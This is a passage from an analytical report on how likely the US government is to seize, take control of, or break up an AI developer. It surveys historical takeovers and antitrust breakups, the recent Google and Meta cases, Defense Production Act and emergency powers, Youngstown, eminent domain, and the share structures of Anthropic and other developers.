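| Nationwide railroad seizures, 1917–50 | 3/8 = 38% | 2/26 = 8% |
| 500 largest companies since 1954, per company per year | 5/(500 × 2) = 0.5% | 2/(500 × 71) = 0.006% |

The second row adds the worst years of the Depression and most of the Vietnam War, when the government took over no companies under this rule. Including these years cuts the crisis rate by almost half. The original 85% partly reflects hindsight, because it counts only the wars and crashes that produced takeovers.

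The first and last rows measure different things. The government took control of five large companies in 2008 and 2009 (Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, AIG, General Motors and GMAC), but only two in the ordinary years since 1954 (Penn Central's railroad and Continental Illinois). The risk to a particular large company was about 90 times higher in the crisis than in ordinary years, but still only 0.5% a year. That rate is probably too low for an AI developer in a war, since most of the 500 companies make nothing the government urgently needs. The railroad rate is probably too high, since railroads are in the table because they were seized so often.

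### Features that recur, and what AI developers lack

Nearly all takeovers before 1953 happened when the government feared that production or an essential service would stop. From then until 2009, nearly all involved failing companies. AI developers currently fit neither pattern well, since they have few unionized workers who could shut down production and investors are still willing to fund them.

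In the 74 years since the steel seizure of 1952, the government has not taken majority ownership or day-to-day control of a healthy American company against its owners' wishes. A simple way to estimate the yearly chance of a takeover is to add one imaginary year with a takeover and one without to that record. This gives 1/76, or about 1.3% a year for the whole country. Even if the true rate were 4% a year, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no cases in 74 years.

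The government also relied heavily on people who already knew how to run the businesses it seized. AT&T's executives kept the telephones working in 1918, and when Roosevelt seized the railroads in 1943, he made their presidents army colonels. The government could remove Avery because his employees could run a department store without him. An AI developer whose researchers sided with its managers would be much harder to run after a seizure.

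Radio is the closest match to AI because it was a new technology with obvious military value. The seizures of Smith & Wesson and Montgomery Ward show that, in wartime, defying the government can also be enough to get a company taken over, even when its product is replaceable.

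## How often dominant firms have been broken up

Most US takeovers began with a presidential order or a rescue and took effect quickly, but a breakup usually requires a lawsuit that lasts for years. The main law used for breakups is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolize a market. The government has rarely used it to split a company that grew large without merging or colluding with rivals.

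### From complaint to breakup

The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) files the case. The agency must prove that the company has monopoly power. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, describes this as the power to exclude competitors and raise prices in a particular market. Much of the argument is about which products that market includes. A company that sells 90% of the country's cola has little power over prices if most of its customers would switch to lemonade if the price rose.

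The government must also prove that the company won or kept its power through acts intended to exclude competitors. A monopoly is legal if it comes from what Judge Learned Hand called "superior skill, foresight, and industry" in 1945.

If the government proves both points, the judge holds a separate hearing on the remedy. A conduct remedy orders the company to change its behaviour, for example by sharing data with rivals. A structural remedy usually makes it sell a business or spin one off to its shareholders. Either side can appeal, which delays a breakup more than any other remedy. According to Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire*, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in a recent Google case that conduct rules could take effect during an appeal, but a divestiture would be harder to enforce.

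The court's work continues after a breakup. In the first eight years after the AT&T decree, the court received 35 to 40 requests a year for exemptions from the decree's terms. By 1993, the average pending request was about four years old.

| Case | Filed | Remedy decision, settlement or end of case | Years taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | 1911 | 4½ | Split into more than 30 companies |
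| United Shoe Machinery | 1947 | 1953 | 5 | Conduct order; forced to sell some assets 15 years later |
| IBM | 1969 | 1982 | 13 | Government dropped the case |
| AT&T | 1974 | 1982 | 7 | Settlement; split took effect in 1984 |
| Microsoft | 1998 | 2000 | 2 | Breakup order, reversed in 2001 |
| Google, search | 2020 | 2025 | 5 | Conduct order; both sides appealed |
| Meta | 2020 | 2025 | 5 | Government lost and appealed |
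| Google, advertising technology | 2023 | 2026 | 3½ | Conduct order |

The median is about five years, and most of these figures leave out the time spent on appeals.

### What a century of cases adds up to

Crandall found 423 monopolization cases between 1890 and 1996 that the government won or settled through a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The 87 criminal cases all ended in fines. Of the 336 civil cases, 172 ended in conduct remedies, 69 in orders to license patents or other intellectual property, and 95 in structural remedies.

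Even the 95 structural remedies include few breakups of dominant firms. In 32 of them, the court only restricted the lines of business a company could enter or the way it sold its products. The other 63 were divestitures or dissolutions, but 43 of those dealt with coordination between firms, and many of the targets were trade associations, such as the Greater New York Roll Bakers. Another 17 undid monopolies built by mergers and acquisitions. The remaining three applied to companies that had gained their power without mergers or collusion: IBM, the Kansas City Star newspaper and AT&T. Crandall adds United Shoe as a fourth because mergers were not a major source of its position.

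A 1956 settlement required IBM to give up some of its capacity to make punch cards, and the Kansas City Star sold its radio and television stations. Neither was a breakup in the usual sense. Of the four companies, only AT&T lost a large part of its core business.

| What counts as a breakup | Cases | Share of the 336 civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any divestiture or dissolution | 63 | 19% |
| Leaving out coordination between firms | 20 | 6% |
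| Single firm, no mergers or collusion | 3 | 0.9% |
| The same, plus United Shoe | 4 | 1.2% |

These shares leave out cases the government lost or abandoned, such as the long IBM case, so the rate per case filed is lower. But the 336 cases include many local cartels, so the rate for cases against a dominant firm is probably higher. Crandall, who had been a consultant to Microsoft in its antitrust case, argues that breakups seldom help consumers. His counts don't depend on that argument, though his categories involve some judgment. For example, he counts Standard Oil among the 43 coordination cases because it was a trust that held many companies together.

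A rate per firm also requires the number of dominant firms, which Crandall does not estimate. Suppose that 25 American companies at any time were dominant enough to attract a case. That makes 2,675 firm-years from 1890 to 1996, so the yearly chance of a breakup was

20 / 2,675 ≈ 0.7%

for all dominant firms, or 4 / 2,675 ≈ 0.15% if only the four companies in the last row count. Over five years, these rates come to about 3.7% and 0.7%. The figure of 25 is invented, and doubling it would halve the rates.

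### Three famous breakups

Standard Oil was relatively easy to divide because it consisted of many companies that already had their own operations. In 1911, the Supreme Court left those companies intact and had the trust hand their shares to its stockholders. The case was fairly quick, but new oilfields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had already weakened Standard Oil's position by the time of the ruling. Its competitors had supplied about 15% of refined oil products in the United States in 1899. By 1911 they supplied a quarter of the kerosene, 34% of the gasoline and nearly 70% of the fuel oil.

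AT&T agreed to its breakup in a settlement in January 1982, during its antitrust trial. Its local telephone companies became seven regional firms. In return, AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses and escaped an older decree that had kept it out of computing. An AI developer that badly wanted something from the government, such as permission to enter a new business, might accept a similar deal, which would be much faster than a contested breakup.

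Of the firms that avoided a breakup, Microsoft came closest. In June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered it to separate its operating system from its other software. A year later, the appeals court in Washington agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the breakup order, partly because Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had talked to reporters about the case. The Bush administration then stopped seeking a breakup. A prediction market on a Microsoft breakup would therefore have resolved differently depending on whether it required a judge's order or an actual split.

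That appeal also made later breakups harder, because the court wanted a clearer link between a company's illegal acts and its monopoly before any judge imposed a structural remedy. This matters for AI because the same court is now hearing the Google search case.

### Breakup by statute

Congress can split companies without proving that any of them broke the law. It did so three times in 26 months during the Depression. The Banking Act of 1933 made banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. The Air Mail Act of 1934 separated aircraft makers from airlines that carried mail, which split the group that owned both Boeing and United Airlines.

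The most extensive breakup came under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. A few holding companies controlled much of the country's private electricity supply through layers of subsidiaries, and some had collapsed after the 1929 crash. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to limit each group, in most cases, to a single connected power system. The companies challenged the act in court, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup provision only in 1946. Over roughly two decades, the number of registered holding companies fell from more than 200 to about 20.

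No Sherman Act case has reorganized an industry as thoroughly, but this reorganization still took longer than most lawsuits. The three laws also came close together during a crisis, as federal takeovers have tended to do.

Congress used the same power against a foreign owner in April 2024, when it gave the Chinese company ByteDance about nine months to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but the president repeatedly postponed enforcement. A statute can force a sale much faster than a court case usually can, but only if the president enforces it.

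### The Google and Meta cases

The government's recent campaign against large technology companies has not yet produced a breakup. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and to allow for a later sale of Android if competition did not recover.

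The judge refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, September 2025). He wrote that Google had not used either product to impose any of the illegal restraints, and that the government had not shown that conduct remedies would fail without a sale. He also applied the test from the Microsoft appeal and found the link between Google's illegal contracts and its dominance too weak to justify a sale, since Google also had the best search engine.

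Judge Mehta's practical objections to a forced sale of Chrome would apply to many AI companies. Chrome depends on Google's computing systems, security and engineers, and more than 80% of its users are outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market. Mehta expected a divestiture to be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

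Mehta wrote in his decision that the "emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." He thought that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers" in a search market where Google still had no serious rival. But he also worried that Google would extend its dominance into AI, so his ban on exclusive contracts covers its Gemini app.

Judge Brinkema's case concerned the technology that sells advertising space on websites. She had found that Google held illegal monopolies there, and the government wanted Google to sell AdX, its advertising exchange. In September 2026, she ordered changes to how the system operates but refused to order a sale. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, reports that Brinkema thought a breakup too complex and criticized the government for not having found a buyer. Brinkema also wrote that AI could "threaten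 the stability and growth" of this kind of advertising. Montoya objects that the market looked stable only because a monopolist controlled it, and that possible buyers had testified they could not commit without examining the business.

Antitrust concerns can make it hard to find a buyer for a very large company. Digiday notes that a sale to an obvious buyer such as Microsoft would have set off its own antitrust review. The sale of an AI business might run into the same problem, since most of the companies that could afford it are already competitors.

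The FTC's case against Meta did not reach the remedy stage. The FTC argued that Meta had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in online services for keeping up with friends. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now compete with Meta for the same users. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reports that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of what replaced that content was "short videos posted by strangers and recommended by AI".

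Boasberg also held that the government had to show that Meta has monopoly power now, not just when the suit began, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. If other courts follow him, the government will have to show that an AI developer still has a monopoly when the court rules, which would be hard because AI models change so quickly.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the government's record at 0–3 in its attempts to break up major technology companies. Three losses are too few to rule out a future win. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as with the takeover record, gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance of a breakup per case. The older counts give 1%, and the true figure for a strong case against a dominant firm probably lies between the two.

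Appeals could still change this count. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides in the search case asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government's appeal seeks to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. That would not split the company, but an advocacy group, Public Knowledge, urged the court to make Google sell Chrome, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026).

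In October, the FTC was still trying to revive its Meta case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The Justice Department had left open an appeal of Brinkema's refusal to make Google sell its ad exchange (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). A breakup could also come from abroad, since the European Commission believes only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026).

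### How an AI company could be split

Google has the most parts to separate, because it trains models, designs chips, rents out computing power and owns applications with billions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on outside companies for computing power, so a court would have fewer businesses to separate and more contracts and investments to undo.

| Possible split | Example | Likely legal route | Main obstacle |
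|---|---|---|---|
| Developer from cloud | Google DeepMind from Google Cloud | Monopolization case or statute | Models and cloud share computing systems |
| Developer from chips | Google DeepMind from Google's chip designers | Monopolization case or statute | Nvidia is the larger chip supplier |
| Developer from applications | Gemini from Search and Android | Monopolization case or statute | Proof that Google used them to exclude AI rivals |
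| Investor from developer | Microsoft from OpenAI, or Google from Anthropic | Challenge to the share purchase | Proof of harm to competition |
| Two merged developers | None so far | Merger challenge | Speed, before the businesses combine |

Investments are legally the easiest to unwind. The Clayton Act of 1914 bars share purchases that may substantially reduce competition, so the government does not have to prove a monopoly. In 1957, the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont's large stake in General Motors, most of which du Pont had bought about forty years earlier. In 1961, the Court ordered du Pont to sell. The government can therefore challenge even old investments, though a forced sale of a stake in an AI developer would leave the developer itself intact.

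In its search monopoly case against Google, the government first proposed that the company sell its AI investments, which include a stake in Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. It then asked that Google report new AI investments, and Judge Mehta rejected that request because it had nothing to do with Google's illegal conduct.

The suits now in court are mostly not about AI development. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* lists five major federal cases against the largest technology platforms: two against Google and one each against Meta, Amazon and Apple. None is against OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If the government won everything it originally sought from Google and Meta, Google would lose Chrome and AdX and Meta would lose Instagram and WhatsApp, but both would keep their AI laboratories. A forecasting question about whether a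 leading developer's parent company will be forced to sell anything would then resolve yes, while one about whether the laboratory will be separated would not.

The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over potential harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). It has since demanded records about safety incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). An investigation like this can lead to new rules for a company or a financial settlement, but a breakup would normally need a separate monopoly or merger case.

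### Rivalry, and what consolidation would change

A monopoly case against an AI developer would start with its market share, and OpenAI's has been high. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and five rivals together received about 500 million, which gives ChatGPT roughly 71% of the total. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Hand thought a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was not enough.

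Yet Mehta found that "the GenAI space is highly competitive", because new companies kept entering, investors were willing to fund them and no model stayed far ahead of the others. A high market share is weak evidence of monopoly power if the company would lose its customers as soon as it raised prices or let quality slip. His finding relied partly on testimony from Google and OpenAI executives, who had an interest in describing their market this way. The rapid turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index supports their account of competition on quality, but it is weaker evidence about users' habits, which may change more slowly.

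A finding of monopoly power would also depend on whether the court looked at consumer chatbots, where OpenAI led by a wide margin, or at models sold to other businesses, where its lead might be much smaller. Even if OpenAI had monopoly power in chatbots, the government would still have to show that the company got or kept that power by excluding rivals. An exclusive deal with a phone maker could be evidence of that, but having built the first popular chatbot would not.

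A merger between leading developers would help the government's case more than anything else. The government could sue under the Clayton Act before the deal closed, when it would be easiest to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* covers such an investigation into the chip maker's $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If officials waited, they might repeat their experience with Meta. The FTC reviewed the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases and declined to challenge them. It later sued, but the market had changed by the time the case reached trial.

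One developer might also gain monopoly power because its rivals ran out of money or could not match its research. That would not necessarily be illegal, so the government would have to look for exclusionary acts, such as contracts that kept rivals from buying advanced chips. Even if it found them, judges might hesitate to divide the company. In the 1953 United Shoe case, the judge refused to split the company, partly because it had only one plant. A court would face a similar difficulty with a developer that had one main research team and one leading model, including how to divide its safety staff.

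But a model is easy to copy, unlike a shoe-machinery plant. A court could order the developer to license its weights to competitors, as courts ordered companies to license their patents in 69 of the cases Crandall counted. That seems a more natural remedy than a breakup for a company with one dominant model, and it would leave the company intact.

Collusion could also lead to an antitrust case. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. If the companies coordinated a slowdown without an exemption, the government could sue them. Crandall's record suggests a court would probably dissolve any joint body they had created and leave the companies intact.

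For forecasts with short deadlines, timing may matter more than any of these arguments. If the government sued OpenAI in January 2027 and the case took the median five years, the judge would decide on a remedy in early 2032, with appeals still to come. A breakup of OpenAI before 2031 would therefore almost certainly require a settlement, a new statute or an unusually fast court.

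## Legal powers to take control of an AI developer in the United States, and the price

The government could seize an AI developer without going to court first, but whether the seizure survived a legal challenge would depend mainly on what Congress had authorized. Existing laws give the president strong powers to buy from an AI developer and restrict its sales, but much weaker powers to take the company itself.

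### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally included a power to requisition property. Congress let that part, Title II, expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The main remaining power to compel companies is Title I, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritize defense orders. What Title I can do to an AI developer depends on what the government demands. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) analyzed the possible demands in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, while the Pentagon was threatening to use the Act against the company.

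The Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to have its orders for Claude filled before those of Anthropic's other customers, if it wanted the same version they buy. Agencies regularly use the DPA this way, including for software, and Rozenshtein considers the power well established. A developer short of computing capacity would have to serve the military before its other customers.

The government has a more contestable claim when it wants the same model without the contract clauses that forbid uses such as autonomous weapons. It can argue that the product is identical and that Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Federal rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply,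 or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

The government's case is weakest if it demands that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress wanted companies to supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authority from Congress before they let officials exercise powers of vast economic or political importance.

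The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But a court might still refuse, as a magistrate judge in New York did when the government wanted Apple's help unlocking an iPhone. That case involved a much weaker law, so it is only a rough guide. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is a form of speech, a question the courts have not settled.

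A president could instead allocate chips and data centers to a government project, which would avoid the objection that the government was demanding a new product. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings that the statute requires the president to make before controlling a material's general distribution. The material must be scarce and essential to defense, and there must be no other way to meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Officials could make these findings more easily about chips than about a model, because a developer can copy a model.

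None of these orders needs a vote in Congress, but Title I has to be in force. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and it had already lapsed for a time in late 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the administration using the Act's funding powers in October, which are separate from Title I. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could meet that condition by declaring a national emergency himself.

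Disobeying a DPA order can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. The threat of an order may be enough to get the government what it wants. Even a successful order would leave the shareholders, board and managers in place, so it would not meet a definition of seizure that requires government ownership or operational control.

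### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze property and block transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Presidents use it mainly for sanctions. They can invoke it without a vote in Congress, which would usually need enough votes to override a veto in order to stop them.

A foreign country or person must have an interest in the property. Most leading developers have foreign shareholders or customers, so the president could try to freeze those shareholders' stakes or block dealings with those customers. Freezing property does not transfer ownership. The act allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack, so the government could not use it to confiscate an American-owned developer.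 The older Trading with the Enemy Act, which the government used to take enemy-owned firms in both world wars, also covers only foreign interests.

The 1977 law exempts "information or informational materials", which could protect some of what an AI model produces. Federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 to block orders against TikTok. In early 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorize the president's emergency tariffs, which suggests that the justices would also resist its use to take over a company. Export controls have been more effective, as in the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models, but they leave the owners in charge.

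### Youngstown and seizure without a vote

Truman seized the steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, hours before a strike was due. His commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and a district judge ruled for them three weeks after the seizure. On 2 June, the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

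Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, but Truman had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies to settle strikes. Black held that Truman's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep factories running at home.

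Later courts have relied heavily on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who put presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorized the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events.
3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants**, whether it has stated this or only implied it. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

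Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had passed seizure laws with conditions that Truman did not follow.

One of the two statutes Black mentioned was Title II of the DPA. The other, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It lets the president place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. If the company refuses to fill the order, the president can take possession of its plant and operate it, but the government must pay fair compensation. This is probably the best existing authority for seizing an AI lab. But it was written for factories, and a court would have to decide whether a model counts as an article or material. A developer could also avoid seizure by filling the order under protest.

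| Presidential action | Likely category | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure under a new law that allows it | Authorized | Strong; most of the dispute would be about payment |
| Seizure after a lab refuses a compulsory military order | Authorized, if the 1948 law covers AI models | Uncertain |
| Wartime seizure without a statute | Conflicts with Congress, or twilight | Poor, but better in a grave emergency |
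| Peacetime seizure without a statute | Conflicts with Congress | Very poor |

In the last two cases, the owners would argue that Congress does not want presidents seizing companies at will, because it dropped the broad requisition power in 1953 and kept a narrower one. The government would reply that Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI lab. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld measures that ended the Iran hostage crisis, partly because Congress had long accepted similar agreements. But presidents have not regularly seized healthy American companies since 1952, so Congress has had no such practice to accept.

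A severe enough emergency could still change the result. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought a president might have independent power to act in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for handling it. A judge who believed that a lab's next model could help someone build a biological weapon might hesitate to order the government to return the lab immediately.

Winning in court would also help an AI lab's owners less than it helped the steel companies. Truman's officials held the mills for eight weeks and then gave them back. In that time, officials could copy an AI lab's weights and methods, and a court order returning the lab might not undo the damage.

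### New legislation

Congress could remove most of the doubt about the government's authority by passing a law that allows a seizure, requires licences for large training runs, or makes developers issue shares to the government. A bill needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress has acted quickly in emergencies, as it did with the telephone system in 1918 and the banks in 2008.

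Some recent proposals would restrain the government instead. A Senate defense committee wants to limit the Pentagon's purchases of company shares and to add an oversight board and briefings for Congress (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). The House bill on the DPA would also regulate share purchases.

The Constitution bars laws that single out a person or company for punishment without trial. TikTok's owner argued that the law forcing a sale did this, but the appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2024. A statute naming one AI developer could therefore survive the same challenge if its purpose was security. Congress could not itself set the price of the company, because courts decide what counts as fair payment.

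### Eminent domain and just compensation

Eminent domain lets the government take private property for public use if it pays the owner "just compensation", as the Fifth Amendment requires. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government can take company shares as well as land, patents and copyrights. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so national security would almost certainly qualify. But under *Youngstown*, a president still needs a statute that authorizes the taking, and no general law lets officials take control of any company they choose.

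Just compensation usually means market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Courts measure the owner's loss, not the government's gain, so if an AI model helped the government win a war, its military value would not by itself raise the price.

The government may have to pay for more than buildings and machines. During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha and used it for several years. In 1949, the Supreme Court held that compensation had to cover the value of the customer relationships the owner lost. In 1984, the Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. An AI developer could therefore seek payment for lost customers and secret training methods, even if it eventually got its offices and computers back.

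Porcaro uses a hypothetical company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking the whole company would cost the government $200 million. If every share has one vote, the government could instead take 51% for about $102 million and choose the board. The remaining shareholders might argue that the government had effectively taken their property too, but their case would be weaker if the business ran much as before.

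The same 51% stake in Anthropic would cost $714 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it is targeting in its planned share sale. But buying 51% of the shares offered in that sale would not give the government control of the company.

### Anthropic's control shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock on its first page. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives more details.

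| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
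| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Porcaro argues that the government could take only Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares, which together would let it choose every director and decide general shareholder votes. Compensation might be far below $1.4 trillion because neither share has any claim on Anthropic's value. The other shareholders would keep their stock, and their claim to compensation might be weak because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit. The filing also warns investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

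The terms in the filing mostly support this argument. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so the government would probably want both shares. It also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The cash means the government might not have to fund the company immediately.

The Class F share could also disappear after a seizure, because it ends if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. If the government took the share and five founders resigned, the government might lose its majority in shareholder votes but keep the trust's power to choose most directors. A court or a new law might prevent that.

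Anthropic's filing includes possible nationalization among its political risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), although Porcaro suggests that the filing may not warn investors about seizure. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Porcaro's point about the discount is more unusual.

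### Whether the discount would survive in court

A court could put a high value on control. Buyers often pay more than the market price for a whole company because they want to run it, and Porcaro himself expects the two shares to cost more than zero. The trust is the easier target because its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would lose little money. The founders would lose control of a company in which, on Lichtenberg's figures, they own roughly 10% of the stock, worth about $140 billion at the target valuation.

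The outcome depends on whose losses the court counts. The following illustration uses invented figures for the value of control (20%) and the fall in the share price (30%).

| What the court compensates | Price |
|---|---|
| Only the two shares' claim on Anthropic's value | $0 |
| The founders' loss if the share price falls by 30% | About $42 billion |
| Control, valued at 20% of the company | $280 billion |
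| All shareholders' losses if the price falls by 30% | $420 billion |
| The whole company | $1.4 trillion |

The other shareholders would argue that taking control also took value from them. Their case would be strongest if the government ended Anthropic's sales to businesses and used the company's computing capacity for military work. It would be weaker if the company kept operating normally. Since the Class A shareholders never had control, they would have to show a loss beyond the change in who controlled the company.

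The government's 2008 rescue of AIG is a partial precedent. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued over the stake the government took. In 2015, a trial judge found that officials had no legal authority to demand the shares but awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the government's loan. An appeals court later ruled that Starr could not bring the claim itself. Anthropic's shareholders could face the same obstacle, but the government could not argue that a healthy company would have been worthless without its help.

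A judge might also reject the whole method, because taking two shares to avoid paying for a company could look like an attempt to evade the Fifth Amendment. Porcaro acknowledges that the approach is novel. His argument is better evidence that a seizure could be affordable than that it would be legal, since the government would still need authority to take the shares.

### How exposed the other developers are

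A nonprofit owns 26% of OpenAI's stock but can appoint the company's whole board. The government might try to take only that appointment power, much as it could take Anthropic's Class T share. It could also take the nonprofit's stock, which would cost more. Either way, taking control from a charity could raise legal questions about the charity's public purpose.

Votes are concentrated at Alphabet and Meta too, but the shares that carry those votes are also worth money. Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its stock. Alphabet's Class B shares make up roughly 7% of its stock but hold more than half of its votes, because each share has ten votes.

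Porcaro's hypothetical $200 million company shows how much the cost of control can differ between these structures. The figures use the ordinary share price and include no premium for control.

| Voting structure | What the government takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 51% of the stock | $102 million |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's 26% and its power over the board | $52 million |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's 13% | $26 million |
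| Alphabet | All Class B shares, roughly 7% | About $14 million |
| Anthropic | Class F and Class T shares | $0 |

A 7% stake in Alphabet might be enough for control, but the company is so large that the stake could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The government would also take on Search and YouTube when it might want only Google DeepMind. Meta presents a similar problem. At both companies, high-vote shares generally become one-vote shares when their owner transfers them. If that rule applied to a seizure, the government could pay for the shares and still not get control.

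## Security triggers: war, refusal to supply and dangerous capabilities

The government's legal powers matter to a forecast only if officials have a reason to use them. Officials could have one if a war made AI scarce, a developer refused to supply the military, or they decided that a model was too dangerous to leave in private hands. The United States faced some version of each situation in 2026, but the government did not take over any AI company.

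| Trigger | Why a takeover becomes more attractive | What an observer would probably see first |
|---|---|---|
| War, or a sudden Chinese lead | The military needs computing power that civilian customers are using | Priority orders for chips and data centers |
| Refusal to supply | No other supplier can or will do what the military wants | A deadline, then a compulsory order |
| Dangerous capabilities | Officials doubt that the company can secure or control its model | Limits on who may use the model, then officials with power to stop its training |

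### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these bans. The Pentagon was content with this arrangement for a long time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

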